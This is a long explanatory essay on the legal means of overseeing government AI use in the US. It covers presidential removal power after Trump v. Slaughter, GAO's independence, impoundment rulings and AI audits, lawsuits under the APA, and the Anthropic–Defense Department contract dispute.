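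About six weeks later, in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), three D.C. Circuit judges suspended the order. They reasoned that Congress must use very clear language to limit the president's removal power. The Supreme Court had occasionally inferred a limit without such language, but only for bodies that decide cases, and the privacy board only analyzes and advises. LeBlanc and Felten argued that the board could not do its job without a quorum. The judges answered that the Supreme Court had heard similar arguments about two other agencies and let the dismissals there take effect anyway.

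The two board members won in the trial court but could not return to work while the government appealed. The appeals court then put the case on hold to wait for *Slaughter*, according to *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025).

Congress could add explicit removal protection to the privacy board's statute with one sentence, but that sentence might be unconstitutional. The board has a better case for protection than the FTC because it writes no rules for companies, decides no disputes and sues nobody. But it sits in the executive branch and advises the president, who can argue that presidents must be free to choose their own advisers. *Slaughter* did not resolve this question. The board has no implied protection because it is purely advisory, but its advisory role may also be the best argument for allowing Congress to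 protect it explicitly.

### The case for presidential control and the case for insulation

The democratic argument for presidential control is that voters choose one person to run the executive branch, and they can punish that person at the next election only if it is clear who made a decision. Roberts relied on Hamilton's warning that when several people share executive power, each can blame the others. He also argued that commissions independent of the president are still subject to politics, because Congress usually gains the influence the president loses. He cited a 2001 article on this point by Elena Kagan, who is now a justice and joined the dissent.

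Writing for a law group that supports the ruling, Caruso (2026) complains in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* that commissioners protected from removal could make decisions affecting millions of people "with no meaningful check on their power." This is a serious concern for AI oversight. Suppose a president wins an election after promising to bring AI diagnosis to veterans' hospitals, and a board appointed by the previous president blocks it for three years. If the board is wrong, patients may die of illnesses the software would have caught, and voters have no way to remove the board.

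Sotomayor replied that the Constitution values stability and impartial administration as well as accountability. Elected legislators and presidents had created the commissions, so insulating them was itself a democratic choice. Presidents also kept a good deal of influence. They chose the chair, shaped the budget through OMB and could dismiss a commissioner for neglecting the job. The FTC's priorities changed noticeably from Bush to Obama to Trump to Biden, even though its members had for-cause protection.

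Even Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, was worried about the result. Congress had given commissions broad powers to make rules and judge cases, perhaps because it believed that presidents would not control them. A president can now combine those powers. A business that falls out of favor might survive an investigation by one agency, Gorsuch wrote, but not a hostile rule from a second and a prosecution under the rules of a third. An AI company that refused to work with the government would be exposed in the same way, so a commission under the president's control could also be used to punish developers who object to a deployment.

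The democratic argument is much stronger against a body that gives orders than against one that only reports. Members of a body that gives orders can overrule a policy that people voted for, while a critical report leaves the decision with the president and tells voters more about it. In one of the passages Roberts quoted, Hamilton listed the public's chance to discover officials' misconduct among the main safeguards of a republic. That is a good reason to protect an AI auditor from removal even if the president may fire an AI regulator, though the majority did not say that the Constitution allows such protection inside the executive branch.

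The ruling favors whichever party next wins the presidency. A Democrat elected in 2028 could dismiss every Trump appointee at the FTC on the first day. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) predicts that regulatory policy will swing more from one administration to the next. Companies might then find it harder to plan around AI safety rules that could last only four years.

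### What a statute can still do

Congress keeps a good deal of control over how an agency works. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules about the procedures agencies must follow. The table applies this point and the 2026 rulings to a future AI board in the executive branch.

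| Rule in the statute | Legal position after *Slaughter* | How a president could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| For-cause protection for members who regulate companies | Almost certainly unconstitutional | No need to |
| Senate confirmation of members | Settled | Leave seats empty |
| Quorum and supermajority votes | Mostly settled | Fire enough members to stop all votes |
| Professional qualifications | Settled if reasonable, disputed if very narrow | Find a qualified ally |
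| Party balance | Disputed | Fire the other party's members |
| Rules on who takes over a vacant post | Disputed if they leave the president little choice | Pick the friendliest eligible person |
| Advisory or reporting-only functions | Congress can create such a body; whether it can protect the members is disputed | Fire the members |

Qualification requirements have the longest-standing legal support. Even in *Myers*, the Court accepted that Congress may require appointees to have relevant qualifications, as long as they are not so narrow that Congress in effect chooses the appointee. An AI statute could safely require experience in auditing or software testing. Requiring members to come from a list drawn up by congressional leaders would be much riskier. Neither rule would stop a president from firing a qualified member.

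A party-balance requirement is more doubtful because it limits whom the president may appoint. *Slaughter* did not strike down the FTC's party limit, but challengers could cite the majority's view that presidents must be able to work with people they trust. The limit also does little by itself, because it caps the president's party at three seats but does not require the president to fill the other two.

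Succession rules can keep a complete outsider from taking over, as the limits on acting inspectors general have done. A commission's statute could let the remaining members choose an acting chair when the post is empty. The president would probably object that this gives executive power to someone the president did not pick. The rule is easier to defend if the president can also fire the acting chair.

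A supermajority rule could make the party limit more useful. If a five-member board needs four votes to approve an AI system, and no party may hold more than three seats, the president's party cannot approve the system alone. But the president still nominates the other party's members and could look for ones who agree with the administration.

Quorum rules can help or hurt, depending on what happens when the board cannot vote. Surveillance programs did not need the privacy board's approval, so the loss of its quorum held up its reviews while the programs continued. Congress could reverse this for AI by forbidding an agency to use a high-risk system until a board has approved it. A president who fired the board would then block the administration's own deployment. The Congressional Research Service warns that rules like these can leave an agency slow or unable to act, which would be a real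 drawback if the system were useful and safe.

Such a law would also have to survive a veto, and its effectiveness would depend on the Senate. A Senate controlled by the president's party could confirm a more agreeable board within weeks. An opposition majority could refuse to confirm the replacements and keep the system switched off for as long as that majority lasted, provided the agency obeyed the law.

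## Congress's own auditor, the Government Accountability Office

GAO belongs to the legislative branch, so the president cannot fire its head as he fired the FTC's commissioners. But he can nominate the next head, and the job fell vacant while his party held the Senate.

### A post that seldom falls vacant

Only impeachment or a joint resolution of Congress can end the comptroller general's 15-year term early, according to Ungovr's *Government Accountability Office*. The resolution must cite a ground such as neglect of duty or malfeasance, and it needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. A determined president and a compliant Congress could therefore remove a comptroller general, although Congress has never done so and Senate opponents could filibuster the resolution.

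If the comptroller general's post falls vacant only when a 15-year term ends, the chance of a vacancy is about 27% during a four-year presidency and 53% during an eight-year one. A president also needs a Senate that will confirm the nominee. The president's party controlled the Senate for about 28 of the 46 years from 1981 to 2026. At that rate, the chance that a vacancy opens in a given four-year term while the president's party controls the Senate is about 16%. These figures are rough because a comptroller general can resign early, as David Walker did in 2008 after less than ten years.

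A vacancy at the top of GAO also helps the president less than one at an inspector general's office, because the departing comptroller general, not the president, picks the acting head from GAO's senior staff. When Gene Dodaro's term ended in December 2025, he appointed Orice Williams Brown. She had worked at GAO for more than 30 years and had been its second-in-command since 2021, according to GAO's *Orice W. Brown Biography* (2026). Acting heads can serve for years. James Hinchman ran GAO for 25 months in the 1990s, and Dodaro was acting head from March 2008 until the Senate confirmed him in December 2010.

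But an acting head has a weaker position. Debt Dispatch's *A Strong GAO is Essential to Fiscal Responsibility* notes that Brown lacks the tenure protection of a confirmed comptroller general. In *Is the GAO the Next Battlefield*, Matthew Lawrence (2026), a law professor who has worked at OMB, warned in January that the administration might deny that an acting head had any constitutional authority, and that perhaps nobody would have standing to challenge that position. He also thought that senators might accept a poor nominee to avoid that fight.

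### The commission that Republicans skipped

A 1980 law created the ten-member commission that recommends candidates. Its members are the speaker of the House, the Senate's president pro tempore, the majority and minority leaders of both chambers, and the chairs and senior minority members of two oversight committees. A party that controls both chambers holds six of the ten seats. The minority can interview candidates and argue for its favorites, but it cannot block a list.

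The process has still produced nominees whom both parties accepted. Krawzak (2026), in *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down*, recounts its history. In 1981 the commission proposed eight people, and Reagan chose Charles Bowsher. After Bowsher's term ended in 1996, the commission could not agree, so Republicans and Democrats each sent Bill Clinton a list. Clinton nominated Walker, who was on both lists and on Clinton's own. For the next vacancy, the commission interviewed about 20 candidates and again split by party before Barack Obama nominated Dodaro.

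On a Wednesday afternoon in November 2026, Republican staff on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee asked some Democratic offices to submit candidates' names by 8 a.m. the next day. Trump nominated Eric Ueland of OMB the following Monday. In response to complaints, Rand Paul, the committee's chair, said that Democrats had known about the vacancy for months and that each party had submitted its own list last time. He was right about the lists, but in the past the commission had sought applications and interviewed candidates first.

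The 1980 law has no penalty for skipping the commission, so enforcement depends on senators. At his hearing, Ueland said, "I'm not here as a plant" (Heckman and Newhouse, 2026). The committee approved him 8–7 on party lines. John Curtis, one of the Republicans who had doubts, supported him after receiving assurances about GAO's independence.

Thom Tillis, the retiring Republican who wanted a separate vote, was harder to satisfy. Raw Story's *Trump snubbed again as outgoing GOP senator stalls 'nuclear' rush* (2026) reported on December 4 that he had refused to let the Senate speed up the nomination. He called the process a "tactical nuclear weapon" on Senate norms. Political Wire's *Thom Tillis Confirms He’ll Keep Blocking Nominee* (2026) reported that he objected to the process rather than to Ueland. Republican leaders had to decide whether to spend some of their last weeks in the majority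 on a full debate. If they run out of time, Maggie Hassan, the Democrat who will take over the committee in January, plans to look for a nominee both parties can support.

The main concern is Ueland's present job. As comptroller general, he would judge the legality of spending decisions he had helped oversee, and his term would last until 2041 or later. A president's appointee can still be independent. According to *Washington Monthly*, Bowsher, a Reagan appointee, published such a harsh assessment of the Reagan administration as it left office that *The Wall Street Journal* dismissed it as a "political exercise." But Bowsher did not come from the office he was criticizing, and the commission had proposed him.

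Congress could also end the president's role in choosing GAO's head. It did this in 2023 for the architect of the Capitol, who manages the Capitol's buildings, and in June 2026 the House passed a bill by voice vote to do the same for the librarian of Congress. A similar law for GAO would protect it against an unwilling president but give more influence to the majority in Congress, which might oppose scrutiny just as much.

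### Why GAO cannot give orders

GAO's independence from the president limits the powers Congress can give it. A 1985 deficit-reduction law had the comptroller general calculate automatic spending cuts, which the president then had to carry out. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down this part of the law 7–2.

The Court reasoned that the comptroller general is answerable to Congress because Congress can remove that officer. It also reasoned that deciding which cuts a law requires, and binding the president to that decision, is executing the law. Congress may not execute the laws it passes, so it cannot give that job to an officer it can remove. Justice Byron White dissented, arguing that Congress had little real control because removal by joint resolution usually needs the president's agreement. The majority thought the possibility of removal was enough to make an officer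 subservient.

Congress therefore could not give GAO the power to license an AI model or order an agency to switch off a benefits algorithm. A law that automatically cut off a program's funding after a bad GAO report would probably be unconstitutional too, because GAO's judgment would again bind the executive. An AI regulator in the executive branch could give such orders, but after *Slaughter* the president can fire its members. Congress can protect an auditor in its own branch, but that auditor can only investigate, report and recommend.

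Lawrence notes that America First Legal, a group founded by Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, is suing GAO on the theory that it is an executive agency. If a court fully accepted that theory, the president could claim the power to fire the comptroller general. The theory also contradicts the administration's reason for dismissing GAO's opinions, which is that GAO is part of the legislative branch.

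### Records that an agency refuses to hand over

Federal law gives GAO a right to agency records. If an agency refuses to provide them, the comptroller general can send a written demand, and the agency head has 20 days to respond. If the agency still withholds the records, the comptroller general reports the refusal and may then sue. The president or the budget director can block the suit by certifying that the records fall under certain secrecy exemptions and that disclosure would substantially harm government operations.

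GAO has tested its power to sue for executive branch records only once in a major case. In 2001 two senior House Democrats, John Dingell and Henry Waxman, asked it to find out whom Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force had met. Cheney refused to provide the records, and Comptroller General David Walker, the head of GAO, sued in February 2002. Judge John Bates dismissed *Walker v. Cheney* that December for lack of standing. He held that Walker had suffered no personal injury, and that any injury to Congress was too vague because neither chamber nor any committee had voted to demand the records. Republicans controlled the House, so such a vote was unlikely.

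Walker decided not to appeal. The district judge's ruling did not bind other judges, but a ruling on appeal could have. *The US General Accounting Office*, a journal article about the dispute, called GAO's future as a powerful auditor "highly uncertain" at that point. In January 2017 a Republican Congress passed a law confirming that GAO may sue for the records it needs, and Trump signed it 11 days into his first term. The law addresses part of Bates' reasoning, since Congress as a whole has now endorsed such suits, but no court has decided whether that endorsement is enough for standing.

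Most agencies provide records when GAO asks, because they deal with it every year and Congress may ask why if they refuse. But Lawrence writes that the first Trump administration repeatedly refused GAO's requests and told agencies to ignore its legal opinions. In November 2026, Government Executive reported that Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins had rebuffed a review of the department's relocation plans as a partisan attack. The outlet wrote in its headline that the planning behind the moves remained "unknown." GAO could face the same problem if an agency refused to explain how it had tested an AI system.

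### The impoundment decisions

GAO's main conflict with the second Trump administration has been over withheld spending. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president can delay spending for limited reasons or propose that Congress cancel it, but must send Congress a message first. If the president withholds money without a message, GAO must investigate and report. GAO asks the agency's lawyers for the facts and their legal reasoning. It then decides whether officials needed the delay to run the program properly or withheld the money because they disagreed with the policy, which the law forbids.

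Dodaro said GAO had opened 39 investigations by mid-2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Recent GAO Decisions Demonstrate the Limits of Impoundment*. That year GAO found that the administration had illegally withheld money for electric vehicle chargers, preschool programs, libraries, medical research and disaster relief, according to Talking Points Memo. But GAO found no violation when the Interior Department paused one infrastructure program for about a month in early 2025. The department had resumed payments and missed no deadline, and the law gave it wide discretion, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Latest Round of Impoundment Decisions Shows the Importance of the GAO*.

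Pasachoff, Glass and colleagues (2026), in *GAO data reveal the decline of ordinary appropriations law*, counted 12 GAO decisions on spending law from Trump's second inauguration to mid-July 2026. Only one directly answered a specific request from Congress. GAO issued the other 11 under its reporting duties in the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, although eight of them cited a letter from Democrats on the budget committees. Those duties are important under unified government because they let GAO investigate without a committee chair's permission.

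The decision on the $810 million, which Trump had cancelled through a *pocket rescission*, came in September 2026. The 1974 law allows the president to hold money for 45 days while Congress considers a proposal to cancel it. If the president sends the proposal fewer than 45 days before the fiscal year ends, the money can expire before Congress acts, so the president gets the cut without a vote. A president could use the same method on the budget of an AI testing program.

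### The only official who may sue

The 1974 law also lets the comptroller general sue to make the executive release money, but only after notifying Congress and waiting 25 days of session. GAO has used this power once, in 1975, over housing money. The case ended without a ruling on the merits after the Ford administration released the money.

Two court decisions in 2025 made GAO's power to sue much more important. In *Global Health Council v. Trump*, a D.C. Circuit panel ruled in August that aid groups could not sue to enforce the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, because Congress had left enforcement to the comptroller general. The panel's later amended opinion left room for suits based on the spending laws themselves, and a district judge ordered the administration to commit the money on that basis. In September the Supreme Court suspended that order, which covered about $4 billion in foreign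 aid. The majority said the government had made a sufficient showing, at that early stage, that the Act barred the groups' suit. The ruling is interim and may not apply to every spending dispute, but it suggests that in some disputes only GAO can sue.

GAO has not sued, and a spokesperson told MeriTalk that a lawsuit was a "last resort." One reason for caution is that, under *Bowsher*, a court could hold that suing to enforce a spending law counts as executing it, so an officer of Congress may not bring the case. GAO would then permanently lose the power to sue. The funds could also expire before the case ended, and a suit would give opponents in Congress another reason to cut GAO's budget.

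Lawrence thinks GAO should sue over impoundments anyway. The courts' reading of the law strengthens this argument, because money that nobody else can sue for stays withheld if the comptroller general does nothing. The threat of a lawsuit also weakens if GAO never sues. Brown has reason to be careful as an acting head without tenure protection, but a confirmed successor might be even less willing to sue. Raw Story, citing The Hill, reported that Tillis worried Ueland would become the only official able to sue his former office on Congress's behalf.

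The testing center and the inspectors general also depend on money that OMB releases, as the closure of the IGs' council showed. If a president withheld an AI watchdog's budget, its staff and the public might have no case of their own under the 1974 law. A law authorizing the watchdog's beneficiaries to sue would make the protection less dependent on the Comptroller General.

### Attempts to shrink it

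Congress decides GAO's budget, so a hostile majority can do more damage than a hostile president. After Republicans won both chambers in 1994, they sharply cut the budgets and staff of Congress's support agencies, according to *Did the Republican Revolution Hamstring Congressional Oversight?*. They weakened their own auditor even though they had an opposing president, Bill Clinton, to investigate. Republicans saw GAO as too close to the Democrats who had run Congress for decades, and they wanted to show they would cut their own institution. GAO had more than 5,000 employees in the late 1980s and has about 3,000 now.

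Pasachoff and her coauthors report that the House Appropriations Committee voted for large cuts to GAO's budget again in 2025 and 2026. The 2025 bill would have reduced its funding by about half, from $812 million to $415 million, and made it harder for GAO to sue over impoundments. The final law kept GAO's funding flat, even though Republicans controlled both chambers. GAO helps its case by publishing its own estimate of the financial benefits it produces, which was $62.5 billion for fiscal 2026, or roughly $77 for each dollar of its budget.

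One of critics' two main complaints about GAO is bias. In January 2020, GAO found that withholding military aid from Ukraine was illegal. Because of that finding, Republicans in The Daily Wire's *'GAO Has Lost Credibility'* accused it of playing a partisan role in Trump's first impeachment. The next year, GAO cleared Joe Biden of impoundment for halting construction of the border wall, and Republican leaders said it applied a different rule to each party.

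The wider record does not support the charge that GAO favors Democrats. GAO found no violation when the first Trump administration moved $1.8 billion from other purposes to build the border wall. In June 2026 it found that Biden's Homeland Security Department had broken spending law in 2022 by creating a board on disinformation. That finding came four years late and embarrassed nobody still in office, but a partisan Democratic office would have had little reason to publish it.

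The other complaint is that GAO has drifted from its job. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues in *Reforming GAO for the Twenty-First Century* that Congress should direct GAO to concentrate on saving money and reducing improper payments. It also questions GAO's extensive remote work. Some of this is a reasonable disagreement about priorities, and a narrower GAO might do better financial audits. But an AI system can save money and still make bad decisions about people, so an auditor who looked only at savings could miss the problem.

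A congressional majority can ignore GAO's legal opinions, just as the president can. In 2025 GAO concluded that Congress could not use a fast-track procedure to overturn California's permission to set stricter vehicle emission rules, but Senate Republicans used it anyway.

### Who asks GAO to investigate

GAO gives first priority to studies that a law or committee report requires. Requests from party leaders, committee chairs and the senior minority members of committees share second priority, and requests from other members come last. The minority can therefore get a professional audit without a subpoena, but it cannot make the majority hold a hearing on the result. The person who requested a report can delay its release by no more than 30 days.

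Law professor Anne Joseph O'Connell raised the question of political influence on GAO in the title of her 2007 paper, *Auditing Politics or Political Auditing?* Requests for GAO's legal decisions have become more partisan since then. Pasachoff and her coauthors examined who requested GAO decisions on spending law under each president since 2001.

| Administration | Agencies' share of all requests | Who asked in Congress |
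|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush | Almost half | Democrats, Republicans and bipartisan groups about equally |
| Obama | More than half | Almost two-thirds Republican, a quarter bipartisan |
| Trump, first term | 30% | More than 80% Democratic |
| Biden | More than half | Only Republicans |
| Trump, second term, to mid-July 2026 | None | Only Democrats |

Under Bush and Obama, members of the president's own party asked GAO whether the administration was spending money legally, but none did under Biden or in Trump's second term. Agencies have also stopped asking for formal advice, although they may still consult GAO privately. The drop in agency requests follows the administration more than party control of Congress, since agencies under Obama and Biden asked often during both unified and divided government.

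Kennedy (2023), in *Always Watchful*, examined GAO's ordinary reports from 1995 to 2022 and found that, unlike hearings, they were more common when the priorities of Congress and the president were aligned. Kennedy's explanation is that members value GAO for useful, nonpartisan information, so they use it more when they can work with the president on policy.

The two findings are compatible because the president's allies seldom want a legal decision on whether the president broke the law, but they can use a report on how well a program works to improve it. An audit of an AI system could be either kind of review, depending on the request. A majority is more likely to support a request to check whether a department's fraud detection is accurate than one to investigate whether the secretary ignored warnings about it. Congress can also require the audit by law, so that a later majority would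 have to pass another law to stop it.

### What GAO found when it examined federal AI

GAO's largest review of the government's AI inventories came out in December 2023, under Biden and a divided Congress. It compared what 23 agencies had published with what federal law and White House guidance required. Twenty of them reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI. Only five provided complete information for each use, and the other 15 had gaps or errors, such as omitting a use's stage of development. The review led to the 35 recommendations to 19 agencies.

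An inventory check cannot show whether the software works. GAO went further in a February 2024 audit of the Department of Homeland Security's use of AI for cybersecurity. The department's inventory listed two such systems, but officials told the auditors that one was not AI. The other scans reports of cyber threats for personal information so that staff can remove it before sharing the reports.

The auditors tested that system against 11 practices from a framework GAO had published in 2021, such as setting clear goals, measuring performance and planning to monitor the system over time. The department followed four practices fully and five to varying degrees. It had not documented where the data used to build the system came from or assessed whether the data were reliable. Without those two steps, nobody could know how well the tool would find personal information in new reports. The department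 agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations.

A third audit, from September 2023, covered face recognition at seven law enforcement agencies in the Justice and Homeland Security departments. All seven had started using commercial services without requiring training in face recognition. Staff at the six agencies with usable figures had run about 60,000 searches before any training requirement applied. Legislators and lawyers could cite these figures, which came from records that the agencies would probably not have released by themselves.

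GAO kept auditing AI after Trump took office, while Republicans controlled Congress. In July 2025 it reported that uses of generative AI at 11 agencies had risen from 32 to 282 in a year, and it published more AI reports in 2026. Unlike the testing center, GAO did not need the administration's permission to publish its reports.

Agencies can take years to act on GAO's recommendations. Across all subjects, they have carried out roughly 70% to 80% within four years. That is a good rate for an auditor that cannot give orders, but four years is a full presidential term, and an agency may replace an AI system several times in that period. Easy and hard recommendations also count equally toward that rate, although an agency can correct an inventory in an afternoon and may have to rebuild a system whose training data it never documented.

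## What lawsuits against the executive achieve

Within days of a complaint, a judge can order an agency to stop what it is doing, whereas the agency can leave a GAO recommendation unanswered for years. A judge can issue such an order only when someone entitled to sue shows that the executive broke a rule that courts can apply. Anthropic met those conditions when it sued the Defense Department in 2026, but two federal courts reached opposite results on much the same facts.

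### What a plaintiff has to show

Most suits against federal agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), which lets people harmed by an agency's decision challenge it in court. The plaintiff needs standing, a final agency action, a legal standard the agency violated, and a remedy the court can grant.

To have standing under the Supreme Court's test in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), a plaintiff needs a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling would probably remedy. A traveler whom airport face-recognition software has wrongly flagged has such an injury, but one who only worries about being flagged probably does not. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Court turned away lawyers, journalists and others who believed that the government was intercepting their calls with foreign contacts. They could not prove that the government had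 intercepted their calls or was about to, and because the program was secret, they had little chance of finding out.

An agency action is *final* when the agency has finished deciding and the decision has legal consequences. An internal debate about buying software does not qualify, and a small trial of the software may not either.

A court can then set the action aside if it violates a statute or the Constitution, or if it is *arbitrary and capricious*. An action fails that test if the agency relied on factors Congress did not want it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. Judges normally look only at the records the agency had when it decided. An agency that bought a screening algorithm without testing it could have trouble defending the purchase, since it cannot add test results afterwards.

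A plaintiff can win on the law and still not get a useful remedy, as happened to the fired inspectors general. A plaintiff who wants an *injunction*, a court order to do something or stop doing it, must also show irreparable harm and persuade the judge that the order serves the public interest. Congress can also leave enforcement to someone other than the plaintiff, as it apparently did with some disputes over withheld money.

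### When an agency does nothing

Suing an agency for failing to act is much harder. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing lethal injection had asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using drugs it had never approved for executions. The agency declined. The Supreme Court ruled that judges should presume they cannot review a refusal to enforce the law, because an agency has limited staff and must choose which violations to pursue. It also reasoned that an agency that does nothing is not coercing anyone. Congress can overcome the presumption by telling the agency when it must enforce the law.

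Under *Heckler*, a patient could not easily force a regulator to investigate a medical chatbot. A president can often get AI products released without checks by having agencies do nothing, and *Heckler* usually prevents judges from intervening.

In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court explained when a court can compel an agency to act. Environmental groups argued that the Bureau of Land Management had let off-road vehicles damage land that it had a legal duty to preserve. The Court unanimously rejected the claim because a plaintiff must identify a discrete action that the law requires the agency to take, and a general duty to protect land was too broad. Enforcing such broad duties, the Court reasoned, would involve judges in supervising the agency's daily work. As an example, if a law requires an agency to issue regulations within six months, a judge can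 enforce the deadline but cannot dictate what the regulations contain.

### Two drafts of an AI testing clause

Suppose Congress is writing a law for the federal AI testing center. One draft reads, "The center may evaluate advanced AI models before their release." The other reads, "The center shall evaluate each advanced AI model that a developer submits and shall publish its findings within 60 days." A developer submits a model, the White House asks the center not to evaluate it, and the developer releases it without a federal report. A nonprofit that advises hospitals on which AI products to buy sues the center.

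Under the first draft, the nonprofit would probably lose before seeing any documents. It has no legal right to a report, so it would struggle to show an injury. The center has made no final decision that the nonprofit can challenge. The word "may" also lets the center decide which models to test, so under *Norton* a judge has no required action to compel. Evidence that the White House had intervened for political reasons would not help the nonprofit much.

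Under the second draft, the nonprofit can sue on day 61. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court held that voters had standing when they could not get information that election law required to be public. Since *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a plaintiff probably also has to show that lacking the information caused some harm, and the nonprofit can point to the hospitals it cannot advise. Publication by a fixed date is a discrete duty, so a judge can tell from the date alone that the center missed it. The center cannot defend itself by arguing that the model was safe, because the law requires a report on safe models too.

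The judge might still give the center more time. In *In re Barr Laboratories* (1991), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that the FDA had missed the 180-day legal deadline for deciding on generic drug applications. The court refused to order a faster decision because that would only have moved one company ahead of others in the queue. A center with four employees and 30 submitted models could make the same argument, so an executive that cuts the staff also makes the deadline harder to enforce.

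A judge could order the center to publish but could not dictate its conclusions, so the center might comply with a single page that reports no serious concerns. A stronger clause would list what each report must include, such as the tests run, the results and any remaining risks, and would limit what the center may redact. It would also count the 60 days from the model's public release, because under the second draft a developer can prevent the report by never submitting the model.

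### How often the administration loses, and whether it obeys

By mid-July 2025, *The Washington Post* had identified 337 lawsuits against the second Trump administration's policies. Judges had ruled against the administration in 165 of them, many through interim orders that stopped a policy while the case continued. Challengers choose the policies they think they can defeat, and often the courts where they expect to win, so these figures do not show what share of all the administration's actions was illegal.

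The administration has often asked the Supreme Court to suspend such orders through its emergency docket, where the justices act quickly and sometimes give no reasons. By law professor Stephen Vladeck's count, the administration filed 19 emergency applications in its first 20 weeks, as many as the Biden administration filed in four years. The Bush and Obama administrations together filed eight in 16 years. In 2025, the justices sided with the Trump administration, at least in part, in about four of every five applications they decided. The government chooses which losses to take to the Supreme Court, so that rate overstates its chances in an ordinary case. Even so, a plaintiff who wins an early order against an AI program may lose it within weeks.

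The *Post* also found that officials had been accused of defying or frustrating the courts in 57 of the 165 cases, about 35%. The accusations included ignoring orders, withholding evidence and giving judges false information. Judges have also made such findings themselves, which are stronger evidence than accusations. In January 2026 Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge in Minnesota and an appointee of George W. Bush, listed 96 orders that ICE had violated in 74 cases.

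Many of those orders concerned the detention of individual immigrants, so a lawyer could check compliance by finding out where the client was. An order to stop using a risk score would be harder to check. The agency could remove the score from its forms while staff still saw it on another screen, and the plaintiff might need an auditor or a whistleblower to discover this. Judges can hold officials in contempt and fine them, but the US marshals who enforce federal court orders are part of the Justice Department.

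### Relief after *Trump v. CASA*

Until 2025, a single district judge could often block a federal policy for everyone. After judges blocked Trump's order restricting birthright citizenship this way, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. CASA* on June 27, 2025 that they had probably exceeded their powers. Under the ruling, an injunction may give the plaintiffs complete relief but should not go further to protect people who did not sue.

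If one veteran sued over software that ranked patients for treatment, an injunction might now require the hospital only to rank that veteran by hand, leaving the software in place for everyone else. An agency that expected few lawsuits could exempt each person who won.

Plaintiffs can still get broader relief in several ways. People with the same complaint can bring a class action, and less than two weeks after *CASA* a judge in New Hampshire used one to block the citizenship order for a nationwide class of children. Class actions may suit software cases well, because a program applies the same rules to everyone, so its victims can more easily show they share a legal problem. States can also sue over their own losses, and sometimes only a broad order will fully protect them.

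A court can also *vacate* an agency's decision under the APA, which cancels it for everyone. *CASA* did not limit this power, though the government and some justices doubt that the APA allows it. A court can't vacate a presidential directive this way, because the president is not an agency under the APA. Plaintiffs have to sue the agencies that carry out the directive.

### Whether judges hold back when the president and Congress agree

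Courts depend on the executive to carry out their judgments, as Alexander Hamilton wrote in *Federalist* No. 78. If the president ignores a ruling under divided government, an opposing chamber can hold hearings or attach conditions to the next budget. Under unified government, the president's allies in Congress may do nothing, and they can more easily pass a law that reverses the ruling or limits the courts' powers. Judges who foresee this might avoid a confrontation they expect to lose.

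Political scientists have tested this idea mostly on the Supreme Court's treatment of Congress, so the evidence about agencies is indirect. Anna Harvey and Barry Friedman's *Pulling Punches* (2006) followed every federal law enacted from 1987 to 2000. Earlier studies had looked only at laws that reached the Court, so they missed cases that people never brought because they expected to lose. Harvey and Friedman estimated that the 1994 elections, in which Republicans won control of Congress, raised the chance that the conservative Court would strike down a liberal law by 47% to 288%, depending on how they modeled Congress.

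The 1994 elections ended unified government, which fits the theory. But they also gave the Court a Congress that shared more of its views, and the study cannot fully separate the effects of these two changes. Its estimates also vary widely depending on the model. Jeffrey Segal's *Separation-of-Powers Games in the Positive Theory of Congress and Courts* (1997) had found that justices interpreting statutes mostly voted for the outcomes they preferred, with little sign that they feared Congress.

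Matthew Hall's *The Semiconstrained Court* (2014) offers a possible explanation for the mixed results. Hall separated cases in which lower courts can carry out a ruling themselves, such as criminal appeals, from those that need other officials to cooperate. Outside pressure had its strongest effect in important cases that needed these officials. A ruling on an agency's use of AI would also need their cooperation, because agency staff would have to change the software.

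The lower courts did not seem timid in 2025. They ruled against the president in about half of the cases the *Post* tracked, even though his party controlled Congress. They may still have been more cautious than they would have been under a divided government, but there is no comparable count from such a period. A better test will come in January 2027, when Congress changes hands while the president and most of the judges stay the same.

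### Anthropic and the Defense Department

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which software can select and attack a target without a human decision. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had accepted these limits for about two years before its dispute with Anthropic. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

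In fall 2025 the department asked for a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law was not written for what AI could do with data on Americans. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26.

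The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving some up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then posted that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within days, and before Anthropic had received any formal notice, the Treasury, the State Department and other agencies had begun cutting off access.

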